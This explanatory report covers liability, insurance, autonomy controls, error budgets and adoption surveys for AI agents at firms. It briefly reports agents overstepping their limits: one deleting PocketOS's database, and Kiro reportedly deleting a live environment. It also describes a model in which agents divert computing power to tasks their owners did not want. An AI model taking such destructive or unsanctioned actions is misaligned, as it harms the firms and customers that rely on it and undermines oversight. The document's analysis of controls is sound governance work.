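In the United States, a bank normally has 10 business days to investigate a customer's report of a wrong electronic transfer, or longer if it provisionally returns the money. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* warns that a chatbot can receive a message that starts a legal deadline like this one and fail to pass it on. The bank may then miss the deadline, even though the chatbot had no authority to promise the customer anything. The bank may also have to find out whether the same error affected other customers and correct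 it for them. This can cost much more than a single claim because it includes customers who never noticed the error.

### Proposals in the US Congress

On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and didn't take reasonable precautions. The bill would narrow the gap over intent, but it covers only hacking and wouldn't help a customer who received the wrong refund.

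On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan presented the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In Tsoy's terms, such a law would add liability for harm that outsiders now bear, the kind of change that increases safety training.

Neither proposal had become law by early November, when Dickinson Wright noted that the country had no federal statute on liability for AI agents. Hawley disagrees with much of his party and the White House on the issue, and the September hearing ended without agreement on next steps. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, arguing that it could slow US development.

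### Why insurers struggle to set a price

A firm that has to pay for its agent's mistakes will want insurance. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that businesses now face bills from insurers, courts and regulators when their chatbots invent company policies. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard clauses drafted by Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability insurance. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy that pays for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than expected.

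An insurer sets a premium by taking the expected loss and adding something for its expenses and the risk that its estimate is wrong. It can estimate the chance of a warehouse fire fairly well, but it has little history for agents. If 100 insured shops go a year without a $1 million agent failure, the insurer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance is below about 3% per shop, so the expected loss per shop could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $30,000 a year. With a year of records from 100,000 shops and 100 such failures, it could narrow that range to about $800 to $1,200.

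Records of agent failures also go out of date quickly. A firm may switch models twice in a year, and last year's failures may not predict how the new model will fail. Firms that keep their failures private reduce the available data further.

Many shops also run the same few models, so their failures may happen at once. An insurer that covers 10,000 shops, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are unrelated, it will pay no more than $18 million in 99 years out of 100. If they all come from one flaw in a shared model, it has a 0.1% chance each year of paying $10 billion, and otherwise pays nothing. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss. An insurer can limit the total it will pay, charge much more, or exclude AI from its coverage.

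Insurance may also weaken the shop's controls. A shop that pays a flat premium and bears none of the $90 saves $1.50 per ticket by dropping review. The insurer can prevent this by lowering the premium for shops that review. Review prevents $1.89 of losses per ticket, so the insurer could offer a discount of, say, $1.70, and both would gain. But the insurer has to know that the reviews happen and roughly how many failures they catch.

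Catalini and colleagues expect some software companies to act partly as insurers. Instead of selling an agent, such a company would sell correctly handled support tickets and pay for any mistakes itself. It would then have the reasons to check the agent's work that its customer would otherwise have, and usually better data. Only companies with a lot of capital can make that promise credibly, so Catalini and colleagues think a few large ones may dominate the market.

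### Harm that nobody can pay for or trace

Liability deters a firm only up to what the firm can lose. Suppose a shop has $200,000 in assets and its agent has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 million in harm. A control that halves this chance reduces the expected harm by $5,000 a year, but it saves the shop only $1,000 because the shop can't lose more than its assets. If the control costs $3,000 a year, the shop won't buy it. Compulsory insurance could change this, because an insurer that has to cover the full $1 million would charge up to $5,000 a year less for the safer agent. This works only if insurers are willing to offer such cover, which is least likely for rare and very large losses.

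Customers also have to notice the harm and make a claim. If half of those who get a wrong answer notice it and a fifth of those make a claim, the shop compensates only one in ten. Its average loss per failure then falls from $90 to $36, too little to make review worthwhile. To restore the incentive through lawsuits alone, courts would have to award about $414 for each $60 loss, which they are unlikely to do for an honest mistake. A duty to find and repay every affected customer, like the one a bank may face, would restore it without inflated awards, as long as the firm's records show what the agent did.

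Harm can pass through several companies, as when an agent deleted PocketOS's database and Railway's system deleted the backups along with it. *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment* (2024) studies how to divide losses in such a chain. If the company where the trouble started had to pay for everything whenever the others did nothing wrong, companies further along would have too little reason to stop a failure from spreading. In the paper's solution, each company further along also pays for the loss it would be expected to cause if it took efficient precautions. To calculate this amount, a court needs to know the possible losses and what each precaution would achieve, but courts rarely have this information about agents.

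Some risks have no particular culprit. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents divert computing power to tasks their owners didn't want, and total diversion raises the chance of a loss that hits everyone. Each firm takes this chance as given because its own agents hardly affect it. Pinter finds that spending more on checking agents doesn't necessarily make people better off. If all firms check more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which restores some of the agents' incentive to divert computing power. Moving money from AI capacity to checking can help, because it reduces diversion without sacrificing useful production.

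A catastrophe would be harder still to deter. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two developers racing to build AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task. Each would lose the same amount in a disaster whoever caused it, so the size of that loss doesn't affect the choice between deploying first and waiting. Tan calculates that private liability of at least twice one developer's loss could stop the premature race. No court could collect this after humanity's extinction, but Tan argues that the threat would still deter developers, because they can't tell beforehand whether a failure would be that severe. The argument has some force for smaller disasters, but a developer can't pay more than it owns, so the threat would fall far short of what Tan's model requires.

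### Whether liability discourages useful automation

Under full liability, the shop still gains $2.89 per ticket with review, so it would keep using its agent. Full liability would also prevent some automation that shouldn't happen. If the agent got 15% of tickets wrong instead of 3%, a shop that bore $30 per failure would gain $2.35 per ticket with review, and its customers would lose $2.70. Under full liability, the shop would lose 35 cents per ticket and leave the work to its employees.

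Liability discourages useful automation when the firm has to pay for more than the harm, or can't find out what it will have to pay. The shop's expected loss is 81 cents per ticket with review. If a cautious insurer with little data charged more than $3.70 per ticket to cover that loss, the shop would go back to having employees answer the tickets, even though the agent was cheaper after counting its mistakes. Customers who valued an answer at 3 a.m. would also be worse off, and only part of their loss would appear in the shop's accounts.

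In Tsoy's model, strict safety requirements pose a similar danger. They increase training but reduce profits, so firms may decide not to use AI and the provider may leave the market. This supports warnings against heavy regulation, though it is an argument about how strict the rules should be. Employers are generally liable for their employees' mistakes at work. If a firm has to pay when an employee sends a refund to the wrong person but not when an agent does, it has a reason to automate even where the agent does the job worse.

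## How firms decide what an agent may do alone

Even a firm that would pay for every mistake has to decide which actions its agent may take without approval. An agent can have different levels of autonomy for different tasks, so the firm can set a rule for each kind of action and loosen it as evidence of reliability builds up.

### Whether an action can be undone, and how far it reaches

Engineers at Amazon call a decision a "two-way door" if they can easily undo it and a "one-way door" if undoing it would be very expensive. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) describes how Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for the company's coding agent Kiro, uses the distinction. Her team wants as many add-on apps as possible, since these are largely separate from the core product. It takes more care over how Kiro's memory works, because customers come to rely on it.

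Kam is talking about product decisions, but the online shop can sort its agent's actions the same way if it also considers how many customers each action affects.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo, unless the wrong person sees it | One customer | Alone, for the logged-in customer only |
| Draft a reply | Yes, by deleting it | Nobody until someone sends it | Alone |
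| Refund $12 | Possibly, but not worth the effort | One customer | Alone, up to a daily total |
| Refund $2,000 | Only with the customer's or bank's help | One customer | An employee approves |
| Change a price | Yes, except for orders already placed | Every shopper | An employee approves |
| Delete customer records | Only from a separate backup | Every customer | The agent has no such function |

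An agent that can read data but not change it can still leak it, and a leak can't be undone. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company manages reliability, compares two faults in an app that stores contacts. If profile pictures fail to load, engineers fix the problem quickly. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down.

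A firm that lets an agent issue refunds needs to limit the daily total as well as the size of each refund. An agent that may refund up to $50 at a time could still lose $50,000 by making 1,000 wrong refunds. If the payment software also stops refunds at $2,000 a day, the firm can lose no more than that to wrong refunds in a day.

The risk of an action can also change from hour to hour. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google uses agents to run its live systems. Moving traffic away from a group of servers is usually safe, but it can cause an outage when the region is busy. Google therefore assesses the risk of each proposed action under current conditions, such as the time of day and any ongoing incident.

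### An agent that mostly reads

The team that runs the servers behind Kiro gives an agent wide freedom to investigate but little power to change anything. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. The agent searched the logs, ruled out competing explanations and posted a diagnosis with a recommended action in under 14 minutes. The engineer on call read it and decided what to do.

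According to Somarouthu, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, and its access to the team's AWS accounts is read-only. The agent therefore can't delete a live environment, as Kiro reportedly did in the December 2025 outage. A wrong diagnosis could still waste an engineer's time or lead a tired one to make a harmful change.

Amazon sells Kiro, and one successful investigation doesn't show how often the agent is wrong. But Somarouthu also reports that the process for saving lessons from engineers' corrections failed by accepting whatever text was pending. Since the system gives each saved lesson to every later session, one bad lesson could mislead many investigations, even if the agent can't change the live system.

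### What each rung requires

Google gives its agents more autonomy in stages, much like the stages for refunds. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe AI Operator, an agent that responds to alerts. For critical operations, it proposes a fix and waits for an engineer's approval, but it fixes minor incidents itself. An agent may make fixes without approval only in specific, well-defined situations, after a sustained and statistically significant record of success.

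Google builds that record from real incidents. Engineers confirm which fix was right, and nightly tests compare the agent's answer with that fix. The two have to match exactly, including the program and version, so a vague suggestion to "roll back" doesn't count.

An agent can also lose autonomy. If the safety system detects unusual risk, it sends the decision to an engineer, even for a fix the agent could normally make alone. Engineers can pause all agent actions at once.

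The shop could require the following evidence before it gives its refund agent more autonomy.

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| From suggesting refunds to issuing them after approval | The agent picks the right order, amount and card in tests, and the software rejects invalid payments |
| From approval to sampled review | The failure rate is low enough that reviewing every ticket costs more than it saves, and the software limits the daily loss |
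| From sampled review to acting alone | The record is longer, and alarms have caught errors that the shop planted |

A firm can benefit from an agent without giving it full autonomy. When Google tested showing engineers an AI's best guess at the cause of an incident, the average time to bring an incident under control fell by 10%. The engineers still decided on the fix and carried it out.

### How many clean runs are enough

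Suppose an agent fails on a share *ε* of its tasks. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that *n* clean runs leave plausible, a firm sets this chance to 5%:

*(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05*

If a firm sees no failures in a large number of trials, *n*, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3.

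| Clean runs | Failure rate is below | Time at 100 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Less than a day |
| 300 | 1% | 3 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 8 years |

The figure for ten runs comes from *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which uses it to criticize the practice of giving an agent more autonomy after ten clean approvals. The 25.9% is an upper limit on the failure rate, not a best guess. If every failure rate had seemed equally likely before the first run, the chance of a failure on the eleventh run, after ten clean ones, would be about 8.3%.

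A low failure rate can still produce many failures. The paper calculates that an agent that fails 0.5% of the time will fail five times on average in 1,000 unattended actions, and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once.

The test can also hold back a good agent. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks is ten times better than a 1-in-1,000 standard requires, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. After one failure, the shop needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim. If the shop restarts the test and reports only the runs after the failure, it will overstate the agent's reliability.

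### When a clean record misleads

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent, that the failure rate stays constant and that the tests resemble real work. Running the same 30 test tickets 100 times each gives 3,000 runs, but they give little evidence of how the agent would handle other requests. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* recommends repeating tasks, varying how users phrase them and retesting at regular intervals to catch any decline in performance.

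The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the shop's checks catch only 70% of failures, it needs about 4,300 clean runs instead of 3,000 to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

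*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that an agent's record under supervision measures how often failures happen with review, whereas the firm wants to know how often they would happen without it. The shop can partly address this problem by saving each refund as the agent first proposed it and counting the proposals that employees corrected. This doesn't help if employees approve refunds without reading them.

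When a firm changes the model, some of the record becomes out of date. In October 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, and 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live system in the past year. Marshall (2026) reports in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* that 70% of these replacements took a few weeks or more of extra engineering. In 45% of cases, the company either had to rework the software around the model after performance dropped, or went back to the old model.

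The firm can reuse its existing test cases, permissions and alarms, and it can give the old and new models the same tasks. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that manage computer networks, similarly calls for replaying the same faults under different setups and examining the cases where only one setup led to damage. The shop could run last month's tickets through both models in a test system and have employees look mainly at the tickets where the answers differ.

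But past runs alone can't show that very rare failures are rare enough. If the shop changes models every three months and handles 100 tickets a day, it collects about 9,000 runs per model, enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 3,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs, which the shop can't collect before it changes models. If a failure that rare would ruin the shop, it has to make the failure impossible or limit the damage, for example by removing the agent's access to the records.

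### Giving the agent only some of the work

A firm can also let the agent finish the cases it is likely to get right and send the rest to people. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a method for separating the two. Experts grade answers from a pilot, and the firm uses the grades to compare several rules for which answers can skip review. It picks the rule that automates the most work while keeping the error rate among unreviewed answers below a chosen limit, with a chosen level of confidence. The shop might require, with 95% confidence, that no more than 1% of unreviewed answers are wrong.

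The people who handle the remaining cases also make mistakes. *READY or Not* (2026), which evaluates agents for use in companies, combines the agent's measured success on the cases it keeps with an assumed success rate for human review. Suppose the agent keeps 60% of tickets and gets 98% of them right. If employees get 95% of the rest right, the overall success rate is 96.8%. If they get only 80% right because those tickets are harder, it falls to 90.8%. A firm that measures only its agent could easily miss the difference.

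### Error budgets

Software companies have long used error budgets to decide when to slow down. They set a reliability target, such as working 99.9% of the time, and treat the remaining 0.1% as a budget for taking risks. In a 30-day month, 0.1% is about 43 minutes of downtime. A 13-hour outage like Amazon's in December 2025 would use 18 months of that budget.

In *Embracing Risk*, Google explains that the budget settles a conflict between developers, who want to release quickly, and reliability engineers, who want fewer changes. Developers can release until the budget runs out, and then releases stop while the team improves the system. Developers close to the limit start asking for more testing themselves, because they don't want to delay their own launch.

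*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives rules for an imaginary online game. With a million requests in four weeks, a 99.9% target allows 1,000 errors. If the game exceeds that, the team halts every release except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. Stopping releases makes sense because changes cause roughly 70% of outages, according to the policy.

A 13-hour outage wouldn't stop releases for 18 months under such a policy, because the policy counts only the latest four weeks. Google also usually counts failed requests rather than minutes of downtime, so an outage in one region uses less of a worldwide budget.

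Even a month without releases can cause trouble, because developers may keep writing features during the freeze and then release them all at once, as Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) warn in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*. Google expects an unusually high number of failures in the week after a freeze for an event such as Black Friday. Hilton and colleagues suggest giving managers a very limited right to override a freeze, and requiring the team to investigate each override as a failure.

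The shop could give its support agent an error budget too. If the shop requires the agent to handle 99% of its 20,000 monthly tickets correctly, the agent may get 200 wrong each month. The shop could review a larger sample of tickets once it estimates that the agent has made 150 errors that month, and require approval for every refund once the estimate reaches 200. This makes the agent's autonomy depend on its recent record. But some errors do far more harm than others, so the shop also needs a rule to stop the agent immediately after any leak of customer records.

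An error budget restrains a firm only if someone has the authority to stop releases. Google notes that a team struggling to launch features can choose a looser target. This is sensible if customers wouldn't notice the difference, but a firm losing customers to a faster competitor may loosen the target because the budget has started to delay its releases.

### Why rollback can allow faster release

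A failed release uses less of the error budget if the firm can reverse it quickly. Suppose 6% of releases fail, each failed release takes the whole site down until someone reverses it, and the error budget allows 43.2 minutes of downtime each month.

| Time to reverse a failed release | Releases the budget allows per month |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24 |
| 5 minutes | 144 |
| 1 minute | 720 |

Halving the failure rate to 3% would raise the first figure only to 48. So a firm that takes half an hour to recover may gain more speed from faster rollback than from better code.

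Releasing a change to a small share of customers first, which engineers call canarying, has a similar effect. If 1% of customers see a broken checkout for 30 minutes, the shop loses about as many orders as it would if checkout broke for everyone for 18 seconds. Canarying works only if the fault shows up in the small group, and waiting to find out takes time.

AI agents also make rollback harder. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that when agents submit dozens of changes in quick succession, restoring yesterday's version may also remove a security fix made this morning. They recommend building switches into the software so that engineers can turn off one faulty feature and leave the rest running. They also want AI to write repairs quickly, which avoids a rollback but adds another change to a system that is already failing.

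### What companies say they allow

VentureBeat's surveys suggest that companies became more cautious in the summer of 2026. In July, 75% of respondents whose organizations use autonomous agents said they already let some changes reach production on automated tests alone, or were working towards this within a year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). In August, 56% said so. Between the two surveys, the share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

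The August survey had 140 respondents, and July's had 108 enterprises, according to Renascence, a consultancy's news page. A 19-point drop would probably be too large to be chance if samples of this size were random, but both groups were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The August respondents were also not the same people as in July. More of them had the final say over AI purchases, but that doesn't explain the drop, because the figure also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

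The July figure may have been unusually high. In June, according to Machine Learning Times, about two-thirds of respondents allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards allowing them, although that figure may include companies that don't use autonomous agents. The August figure also includes organizations that only planned to allow such changes. Just 32% of the organizations with agents already allowed them, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes.

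Among August respondents whose organizations test AI before release, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw in the past 12 months. Passing a test therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but the tests aren't necessarily bad. If each release that passes has a 1% chance of such a failure, a company with 94 releases a year has a 61% chance of at least one.

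### Whether controls slow automation

Controls cost money and can slow work down. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* describes a "trust tax", the cost of recording every action an agent takes on its own so that the firm can defend it to an auditor. Forrester considers this cost too high at present. Requiring employees to approve every refund also limits how many a shop can process in a day.

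Weak controls can slow automation too. Gartner analyst Anushree Verma told ITPro that AI pilots fail because of unclear value, rising costs and inadequate risk controls. Forrester advises firms to start agents on limited tasks, with approval and rollback, and to give them more autonomy only when the controls justify it. Both companies sell advice on such projects, and neither compares similar firms with stronger and weaker controls. Google gives a more detailed account, in which agents make minor fixes alone because another system checks each action first. But Google also sells AI, and it has far more engineers than most firms and far more past incidents to learn from.

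How much a firm lets an agent do alone depends a lot on whether the firm pays for a control once or on every task. In the earlier example, the chance of a $20,000 leak made it worthwhile for the shop to review every ticket at $1.50 each. Most of that risk goes away if the shop changes its software so that the agent can open only the logged-in customer's records. Suppose four-fifths of the shop's 20,000 monthly tickets involve small refunds, where a failure costs $20 on average. At a 1% failure rate, reviewing one of these tickets prevents only 14 cents of losses, so the shop saves a net $21,800 or so a month by no longer reviewing them. If the new limits and alarms cost $50,000, the savings cover that in a little over two months, and the agent does more work alone.

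A shop with 2,000 tickets a month would need almost two years to recover the same $50,000. Unless it can buy such controls ready-made, it will probably keep approving refunds by hand, or let the agent issue them without the limits or the review.

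## How fast firms are automating and whether controls keep up

It is fairly easy to find out how many firms use AI, but much harder to find out how many let agents act alone, or what controls they had in place first. Even estimates of how many US businesses used AI in 2026 range from about a quarter to more than half, and in one survey of small-business owners the figure was 86%. Much of the variation comes from whom the researchers asked and what they counted as use.

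### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is probably the best guide to AI use by businesses across the country. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the bureau surveys 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample every two weeks, so each answers about once every 12 weeks. In the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, 24.6% of businesses with employees said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. That was up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the bureau's results kept by the consultancy Kent Applied.

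The bureau has changed its question twice in the past 13 months. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which leaves out marketing and bookkeeping. In September 2025, 10% of businesses said yes, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. The bureau then began asking about any business function, and the figure rose to 17.3%. The new wording therefore added about seven percentage points, roughly as much as growth over the next 11 months. Joining the two series would overstate growth by making adoption appear to have more than doubled in a year.

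The second change came in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and adds that this used to be called AI. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the first results, the share of businesses answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers. But among businesses that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the lower overall figure is weak evidence that AI use declined. Two weeks later, the overall figure was 25.0%.

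A year earlier, the same survey seemed to show that adoption had stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that employment-weighted AI use had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop at the largest companies. But *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) calculates that the unweighted share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Both can be right, because the two figures weight firms differently and a year of growth can end in a few weak months. Any stall was temporary. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, Willison's averages rise from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

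Weighting firms by employment matters because most US businesses are tiny. If nine shops with 5 employees each don't use AI and one company with 255 employees does, 10% of the firms use it, but those firms employ 85% of the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% weighted by employment. That is still far below the 69% that Yotzov and colleagues found among executives in four countries at about the same time. The Census question covers only two weeks, so a firm that last used AI a month ago should answer no, but this probably explains only part of the gap.

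Spending records give another high figure. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data come from Ramp, a financial technology company, and cover only its customers, which may well be quicker than average to buy software. They also miss free tools and AI features inside other programs, and don't show how much businesses use the products they bought.

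Surveys disagree most about AI use among small businesses. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its US small-business program in August and found that 86% used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce found 66%, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. In the Census survey, only 21% to 23% of businesses with fewer than 20 employees used AI. The Tribune notes that the Goldman Sachs findings don't represent all small businesses, and owners who complete a business course and answer its survey are presumably keener on new tools than most.

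### From using AI to letting agents act alone

An employee can start using AI by pasting an email into a free chatbot. To use an agent, a firm normally has to connect it to other software, and to let the agent act alone, the firm also has to remove the approval step. Fewer firms reach each successive stage, so adoption figures for one stage are a poor guide to adoption at the next.

The consulting firm McKinsey asks separately about agents, which it defines as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps autonomously. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,719 survey responses from May and June. Among respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their company was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% in 2025. Among those from smaller companies, the figure stayed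 at 22%.

The share of large companies using agents at all rose only from 70% to 73%, so most of the 13-point increase seems to come from companies that were already testing agents and now use them more widely. Controls matter more at this stage because an error can reach more customers than it would in a pilot.

McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and its respondents aren't a random sample. But with 595 respondents from large companies, a 13-point rise is probably too big to be chance. The bigger risk is reading too much into "scaling", because a company qualifies if it is scaling agents in a single function. Even in IT, the most common function, only about 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents.

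These measures are easy to confuse. NDTV's *Firms Bet Big On Agentic AI, But Return-On-Investment Questions Remain* cites McKinsey for the claim that nearly 45% of companies have scaled agents. But McKinsey's 44% figure is for AI of any kind, and its figure for scaling agents across a whole company is about 20%.

Small businesses that use AI mostly use chatbots. Among the Goldman Sachs graduates who used AI, 86% used standalone chatbots and 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*. The agent users were about 15% of all the owners surveyed. In a survey of small-business workers by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling company Ipsos, half used AI at work, but only 6% of those users said they automated workflows with minimal human involvement, according to MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*. That is about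 3% of all the workers surveyed.

| What the figure counts | Who it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for an AI product | Businesses that use Ramp | Over 50% |
| Used AI in the past two weeks | US businesses with employees | 25% |
| Scaling agents in at least one function | Respondents from large companies | 40% |
| Scaling agents in at least one function | Respondents from smaller companies | 22% |
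| Uses agents | Goldman Sachs program graduates | 15% |
| Automates workflows with minimal human involvement | US small-business workers | 3% |

The rows describe different groups, so the table can't show what share of users go on to deploy agents. The last row also only roughly measures agents acting alone, because a worker might have been thinking of an old-fashioned automatic email rule, and "minimal" involvement could still include a daily check.

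The evidence on agents already in use is better, though older. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 in-depth interviews with teams that had deployed agents. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarizes the results: 68% of the agents ran for at most 10 steps before a person had to step in, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. The practitioners limited autonomy because reliability was their biggest problem. Since errors add up over a long task, a 10-step limit was a sensible precaution with the models of 2025. Today's models can work for much longer, but nobody has repeated the survey to see how many firms have raised the limit.

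In the Census working paper, two-thirds of the firms that used AI used it only to help people with tasks. If 18% of firms used AI and a third of those did something more, at most about 6% of US firms had handed any task over to it by January 2026. Handing over tasks is much more common among larger organizations that already have agents. In VentureBeat's August survey, 32% of them let some changes reach production on automated tests alone.

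### What surveys of controls measure

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (January 2026) is a common source for the claim that controls lag. The consulting firm surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organizations' AI programs. Only 21% said their organization had a mature governance model for agents, while 74% expected to use agents at least moderately by 2027.

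According to Deloitte, mature governance includes clear limits on which decisions an agent can make without approval, real-time monitoring that flags unusual behavior, and a record of everything the agent does. This is a demanding standard, and some firms would be reasonably safe without meeting all of it. For example, an online shop whose agent only drafts replies for employees to send has little need for real-time monitoring.

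The comparison between 21% and 74% is also less alarming than it looks, since the 21% describes the present and the 74% is a forecast. The current risk depends on how many organizations already use agents widely without the controls. If 30 out of 100 companies use agents widely and 21 have mature governance, then between nine and 30 companies use agents widely without it, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The published percentages don't show the overlap. Companies with more agents probably have more governance, but Deloitte, which sells advice on the subject, would need to report the two answers together to show it.

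Optro, which sells software for managing risk and compliance, found that 58% of business leaders thought their controls were keeping pace with AI, but only 18% had active measures to reduce the risks (Khaleej Times, *AI adoption outpaces governance as firms deploy autonomous agents*, 2026). Nearly 30% of organizations had never tested for failures such as losing control of an agent. Almost two-thirds reported that, in the past 12 months, an incident involving an agent had exposed data, disrupted operations or lost money.

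These numbers come from four surveys of audit, risk, compliance and cybersecurity professionals in North America, Europe and the UAE, carried out between February 2025 and May 2026. If the 58% and the 18% come from different surveys, the gap partly reflects differences in who was asked and when. If they come from the same survey, at least 40% of leaders were confident without having active measures, which would be a serious finding. People whose job is to look for risk may notice incidents that a sales manager would miss, so their answers are good evidence of whether incidents happen, but not necessarily of whether the benefits outweigh them.

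A firm can't control agents it doesn't know about. Only a quarter of Optro's respondents said they could fully see how employees used AI. The Census working paper, which doesn't come from a vendor, found that employees sometimes use AI in firms that haven't formally adopted it. Among the Goldman Sachs graduates who used AI, about 74% had no formal policy on how employees may use it. This hardly matters for a two-person bakery with a chatbot, but it would matter for a firm whose staff connect their own agents to customer records.

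*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners about how they oversee agents. Before the agent started, about half restricted what it could do. While it worked, 30.8% reviewed changes step by step, and 52.3% checked the result after it had finished. Checking at the end comes too late if the agent has already emailed a customer. While 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, 25.2% said their attention was limited or had declined. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the 25.2% figure may be too low.

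In McKinsey's survey, fast adoption and stronger controls surprisingly went together, at least in a small group of companies. The 92 respondents in this group credited AI with at least 5% of their company's operating profit and called its value significant. Their companies were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most functions. They were also much more likely to be working on the risk of unauthorized or unintended actions, and more of them had decided when a person needs to check a model's output. Tinkoff and colleagues present the controls as part of what makes these companies successful, but success could instead explain the controls, since a successful company with many agents has more reason to build them and more money to pay for them.

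### What would show that controls lag

None of these surveys measures whether the harm agents do per task is rising. To find out, researchers would need to count incidents and tasks over several years and record what the incidents cost. A hypothetical company shows why they would need all of this data.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks agents complete | 1 million | 5 million |
| Incidents | 100 | 300 |
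| Incidents per million tasks | 100 | 60 |
| Average cost of an incident | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Incident cost per 1,000 tasks | $100 | $300 |

The company's incidents have tripled, even though its incident rate has fallen by 40%. The last row is the most worrying because it shows that the expected loss per task has also tripled, probably because the company has given its agents access to more valuable systems without limiting the damage they can do there.

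Even a falling cost per task wouldn't prove that controls were keeping up, because more reliable agents can make up for worse checking. Suppose an agent's error rate drops from 3% to 1% while the share of errors that reviewers miss doubles from 30% to 60%. Customers then see errors on 0.6% of tasks instead of 0.9%, but the firm now depends much more on the agent being right. If the next model is less reliable in some new way, more of its errors will reach customers. To notice that its checks have weakened, the firm has to measure what share of errors they catch, for example by planting some.

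Nobody appears to publish such figures for agents across many firms. Software change failure rates come closest, but they mix agents' work with people's. Cyera's collection of incidents doesn't count successful tasks. Optro's incident figure covers one 12-month period and counts organizations rather than failures, so an organization with one small incident counts the same as one with 50 serious ones. AI providers know how many tasks agents run on their models but often can't see whether a task harmed a customer. The firms that deploy the agents can see the harm but have little reason to report it.

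### Cancelled projects

If firms are deploying agents too early, many will probably abandon their projects later. The research company Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. The deadline is still a year away, and checking the prediction would require a list of projects recorded as they started, which no public source seems to have.

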